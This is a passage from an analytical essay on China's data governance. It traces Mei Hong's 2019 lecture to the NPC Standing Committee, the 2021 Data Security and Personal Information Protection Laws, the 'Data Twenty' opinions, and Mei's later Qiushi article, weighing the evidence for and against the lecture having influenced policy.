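Several Chinese experts argued that big data can grow without sacrificing personal information, and Zhao's report in Legal Daily calls the opposite view a misconception. Stronger protection can also produce better data. For example, a patient who fears that her employer will see a psychiatric diagnosis may lie to her doctor or stay away, which leaves her record false or missing and makes research that pools patient records worse.

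The objection is right that people often exaggerate the conflict. Stopping hospital clerks from browsing through patients' files doesn't harm research. But some protections do, like the random errors that hide 20 extra cases of liver failure. Better techniques can reduce this harm, and clearer laws can prevent a hospital from refusing safe projects out of fear. Both are reasons to work on governance, so the argument for it still holds, though the objection changes it.

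The Chinese government has kept both aims, protecting data and using it. In October 2025, CAICT's *数据要素发展报告* (2025) described the long-term goal of China's data reforms as making data available, letting it flow, using it well and keeping it secure. Protection and use have probably been hard to reconcile, since this was still a long-term goal six years after the lecture.

Another objection is that missing rules were only part of the problem. Wang Yukai regards government data as the priority for public data governance, and argues that officials' traditional habits of thought make them resist opening it. A department that releases its records loses some influence and may be blamed for mistakes they reveal. A new law would not remove the incentive to withhold data unless it also held someone accountable for refusing to share. Wang was still writing about the obstacles eight years after the State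 Council's complaint.

### The state's own use of personal data

Arguments for data sharing often treat the government as protecting people from careless companies, but the government also collects personal data on a large scale. Only the NPC's text can settle whether Mei discussed the government's own data collection, so it would be unfair to accuse him of ignoring it on other evidence.

Whatever Mei said about it, sharing files between government departments creates a privacy problem. Officials may see it as a way to speed up services, but it also lets more people read a person's file. China's Cybersecurity Law limited officials to some extent, as those who obtained information while protecting networks could use it only for that purpose, but most of the law's duties fell on network operators. The GDPR applies to most public bodies as well as companies, although the EU has separate rules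 for the police and leaves national security to its member states.

Some proposals would have given the state a larger role. Ma Yu, a deputy in Shanghai's municipal congress, suggested to Zhao that the government, or state-owned companies acting for it, should own society's data. State ownership would settle some disputes between companies over who owns data. It would also make the government the largest holder of data as well as the writer of the rules, which would increase the need for someone independent to enforce them.

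The Covid-19 pandemic made the issue urgent within months of the lecture. In April 2020, Jiang Xiaojuan, a member of the Standing Committee that Mei had addressed, told an audience at Tsinghua University that data technology was valuable for disease prevention and daily life, and that both the government and companies had to do their part to develop it, according to Caixin Global's *China Must Get a Grip on Data Collection in Wake of Covid-19* (2020). By then, security guards at a station in Wuhan were checking health codes on passengers' phones, which showed whether each passenger counted as an infection risk.

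Cai and Wang argued that the interests of individuals, companies and states in data were out of balance. They proposed putting personal rights first, letting companies trade data as property, and anonymising data for strategic purposes. Anonymity would work for a national count of infections but can't work for a health code, because a guard needs to know whether a particular person may board the train.

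## How was the lecture reported, and did it affect policy?

Xinhua's English report of 26 October mentioned in a single clause that the Standing Committee had heard a lecture on big data, but did not include Mei's views. Readers who wanted his argument had to find the text that the NPC issued.

It is unclear how widely Chinese journals, universities and government websites circulated the text of the lecture, or how much coverage it received abroad. Reprints and citations would show which of Mei's points people took up and which they ignored. One brief news report is too little evidence to call the lecture either neglected or widely read.

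The timing probably reduced coverage of the lecture. Two days later, the Party's Central Committee opened a four-day plenary meeting on China's whole system of government, which was a much bigger story.

### The Party decision of 31 October

The Central Committee's decision on modernising China's governance (2019) came out of that meeting, five days after Mei spoke. Its subjects range from the army to rubbish sorting, and two passages concern data. One, on public administration, calls for rules on the use of big data and artificial intelligence in government, for orderly data sharing and for legal protection of personal information. The other lists data as a factor of production (a basic economic input), alongside labour, capital, land, knowledge, technology and management. It calls for the market to assess what each factor contributes and reward it accordingly.

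This second passage is in the part of the decision about incomes. If data is an input like labour, whoever supplies it has some claim to payment. Tan Hongbo, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explained the difficulty in *数字经济与共同富裕* (2022). Merchants, consumers and internet companies produce data together, but a few large companies hold it and can use it for little or nothing. In a taxi ride booked through an app (not his example), the passenger supplies the destination, the driver the route, and the company the software that records both. A hundred million of these records are worth a great deal even though each is worth almost nothing alone, and no market exists that could set the passenger's share.

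The lecture is very unlikely to have put data on the list. The Party normally spends months drafting such decisions, so five days would have left time for a late edit at most. The idea also predated the lecture. In September 2016, the G20 leaders in Hangzhou defined the digital economy as activity that uses digital knowledge and information as a key factor of production. Xi called for a digital economy with data as its key factor in December 2017, as he recalled in *不断做强做优做大我国数字经济* (2022). He did so at the Politburo session that Mei briefed. If Mei helped to spread the idea, he more likely did so at that session than in the lecture, although China had already endorsed the G20 wording by then.

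In April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on creating markets for factors of production. In *数据要素市场化仍处初级阶段* (2020), Diao Qian and Cai Xiangyu, analysts at Xinhua's economic information service, described this as the first time data had counted as a factor, but they overlooked the October decision. The opinions set three tasks for data: opening and sharing government records, getting more value from data held elsewhere in society, and combining data while protecting it. Diao and Cai found that data trading was still small five years after Guiyang opened its data exchange. They blamed unsettled ownership, doubts about what the law allowed, and the lack of common standards and prices.

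### Two laws that were already on the list

Mei's lecture did not put the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law on the legislative agenda, although the committee that heard him passed both in 2021. The NPC Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan of September 2018 already included both laws. Its plan for 2019 also listed them for a first review. The committee's leaders approved that plan in principle in December 2018 and revised it on 12 April 2019, more than six months before the lecture.

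The 2019 plan also indicates what the committee wanted from each law. It treats the Data Security Law as part of national security, along with bills on export controls, atomic energy, cryptography and biosecurity. It puts the Personal Information Protection Law under "social governance", with bills on veterans and on offenders serving sentences in the community.

That emphasis on security lasted. Watanabe Mariko, an economist at Gakushuin University in Tokyo, reviewed China's data laws in *中国のデータガバナンス* (2022) and concluded that national security would probably take priority over individual rights in a wide range of cases. She also found that the government had given itself broad scope to intervene when data crosses the border. But she credited the new laws with clarifying privacy rights and setting rules for each step of data processing.

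The lecture could still have affected what the laws contained. The committee first reviewed the data security bill in June 2020 and the personal information bill that October, and considered each three times. Members who remembered Mei's talk may have asked better questions. Showing that the lecture influenced the laws would require a member's speech, a drafting note or an official explanation that cites him.

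Members also had less freedom than the formal process suggests. Under the 2019 plan, the committee's Party group had to take major legislative questions to the Party's central leadership. A serious dispute over how far security should limit data sharing would probably have gone to the central leadership too. Mei had already spoken to those leaders in 2017.

The new laws left a hospital that wanted to pool its records with much the same legal uncertainty as in 2019. The Personal Information Protection Law allows the use of personal data without consent for several purposes, including public health emergencies, but medical research is not one of them. The law keeps the old exception for anonymised data. The maximum fine rose from one million yuan, in cases without illegal gains, to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

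The law also applies to government bodies, which may handle personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. But they don't have to tell people about it if doing so would obstruct those duties. If an agency breaks the rules, its superiors or the data protection authorities, which are also part of the state, order it to correct the problem.

The Data Security Law does more for people who want to use data. It requires the state to publish a catalogue of government data to be made public, and agencies must release their data promptly and accurately unless the law exempts it. It also provides for a system to manage data trading. In December 2021, CAICT judged that the basic structure of China's data law was in place.

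### From laws to markets

In 2021, the industry ministry (MIIT) published its own plan, the *"14th Five-Year" Plan for the Development of the Big Data Industry*, which contains very few numerical targets. The ministry wanted to make big data more widely accessible and data more secure, the same two aims Xi had set in 2017.

Neither the plan nor the laws settled who owned data. In a 2022 article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, *数据要素市场化配置的困境与对策探究*, Liu Jinzhao and Wang Shouyang found that unclear ownership, difficult pricing and poor trading arrangements were seriously holding back the data market.

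Two months later, in December 2022, the Central Committee and the State Council issued twenty policy opinions known as the "Data Twenty". These largely avoid the question of who owns data by dividing ownership into three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. For example, a hospital could hold its scans and let a company use them to develop diagnostic software, which the company could then sell. For public data, the opinions encourage agencies to supply results or services and keep the raw records where they are, as the hospitals in the earlier drug example would send only their totals.

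Data pricing is harder to solve through regulation. Buyers can't tell what data is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it, they may no longer need to pay for it. Records that are valuable to one company may also be useless to another.

The National Data Administration opened in October 2023, almost exactly four years after the lecture. It works under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, and coordinates the rules for sharing and developing data, while the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, kept the main responsibility for protecting personal information. Guizhou and several other provinces had set up their own data agencies before Mei's lecture, so the central government had models to copy.

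The table compares these policies with the five headings from Mei's talk in Macau, which are only a substitute for the recommendations he gave the committee. The last column lists what the state had decided or proposed before 26 October 2019.

| Mei's heading in Macau | Later policy | How well it fits | Policy before the lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance systems | The two data laws of 2021 and the National Data Administration | Good on the need for rules, but responsibility is split between agencies | Both laws were in the 2019 legislative plan |
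| Digital economy | A target for core digital industries to reach 10% of GDP by 2025 | Good, though the heading is very general | Xi called for a larger digital economy in 2016 |
| Independent technology | Xi's call in October 2021 for self-reliance in core digital technology | Close | Xi asked for "independent and controllable" technology in 2017 |
| Data sharing and openness | The catalogue of government data in the Data Security Law, and the Data Twenty | Good on aims, with security limits | The State Council complained about closed data in 2015 |
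| Coordinated data centres | A plan for about ten national clusters of data centres | Close | The State Council proposed merging scattered government data centres in 2015 |

Mei's headings match later policy well, but also earlier policy nearly as well. As an adviser, Mei had spent years helping to write the state's plans, so this is to be expected whether or not the lecture had any effect.

The Central Committee's decision mentions neither Mei nor the lecture, but this is only weak evidence against influence because Party documents rarely credit individual experts. A claim of influence still needs positive evidence, and the order of events provides none. Mei also had better ways to affect policy, through his work on national data standards and state research programmes, and any effect of that work on later rules should be credited to him and not to the lecture.

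Later policy has at least changed what governments publish. Fan Haiqin, an engineer at a government software testing centre, reported in *我国数据资源体系建设发展成效与问题研究分析* (2024) that 243 provincial and city governments had opened data platforms. The data sets on them had a combined "capacity" of more than 67.9 billion, calculated by multiplying each data set's columns by its rows and adding the results. A table of 1,000 bus stops with ten facts about each would count as 10,000. This measures how much data a government has released, so a city could score well even if nobody downloads its tables.

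### What Mei kept and what he changed

Mei returned to the subject in January 2022 with an article in Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal. Four months later Fudan University reprinted it in a reader for university politics courses. The article, *大数据与数字经济* (2022), traces the history of Chinese big data policy back to 2015 but doesn't mention his lecture to the legislature.

Mei keeps the three stages of informatization but now dates the first from the spread of personal computers in the 1980s and the second from the commercial internet of the mid-1990s. He also renames the third, from 智慧化 in his earlier popular science talk to 智能化, the more usual word for making things intelligent. He no longer mentions "Internet Plus", which took up much of that talk, and instead presents the digital economy as the policy that big data serves. The article's first sentence repeats, almost word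 for word, a passage from a speech by Xi in the same issue. Here, at least, the language of policy clearly influenced Mei.

He wrote that the two data laws gave the digital economy a minimum guarantee, and asked for further rules on data ownership, trading and movement across borders. The Data Twenty covered these subjects eleven months later. This match is closer in timing and content than any connected with the lecture, but by 2022 so many people were asking for the same rules that his article may have made no difference.

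Mei's most practical proposal was for government departments to link their record systems first and move data into shared storage later, without changing who owned or managed anything. A tax office could then ask the business registry whether a company still existed, without copying the registry. This would ease the problem Wang Yukai identified, that officials are reluctant to share data because they lose influence by doing so. Linking the systems would not make a reluctant department reply, which is presumably why Mei also wanted rules that spelled out each side's duties.

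Mei was more worried about technology than officials had been in their 2019 assessments. He argued that data was growing exponentially while the ability to process it grew only linearly. For example, if a country has just enough capacity to process all its data today, and each year its data grows by 30% while its capacity rises by a tenth of today's level, then after ten years it would have almost 14 times as much data but only twice the capacity, enough to process about 15% of the data.

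However, the result depends heavily on assuming straight-line growth. Mei himself wrote that computer hardware had followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If capacity grew at that rate, roughly 41% a year, it would stay ahead of the data in the example. His argument is stronger for the delays caused by moving huge amounts of data before calculation can begin, which is why he wanted researchers to redesign computers around the data.

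He also cited an estimate that organisations keep only 2% of the data they acquire, and blamed a shortage of computing power. Some of the discarded data is surely not worth keeping, such as years of video of an empty corridor.

The article covers a broader range of risks than the Macau headings do. Mei listed the dominance of a few internet platforms, the uncontrolled growth of online finance, and ethical problems arising from big data and artificial intelligence. He thought traditional competition rules were hard to apply to the platforms. He had served on the advisory board of Alibaba's research arm, so this position did not obviously serve his own interests. But it was also a safe position by January 2022, because China's market regulator had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan nine months earlier for abusing its dominance.

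He said much the same about foreign technology as he had in Macau. High-end chips, operating systems and industrial design software were still "chokepoints", he said, and China needed to develop its own. But he also praised open-source software as the earliest and most successful example of open innovation in technology, and wanted China to plan ways of sharing data with other countries. The trusted data spaces he recommended in 2025 extend his earlier proposal for government departments to companies that don't trust one another.
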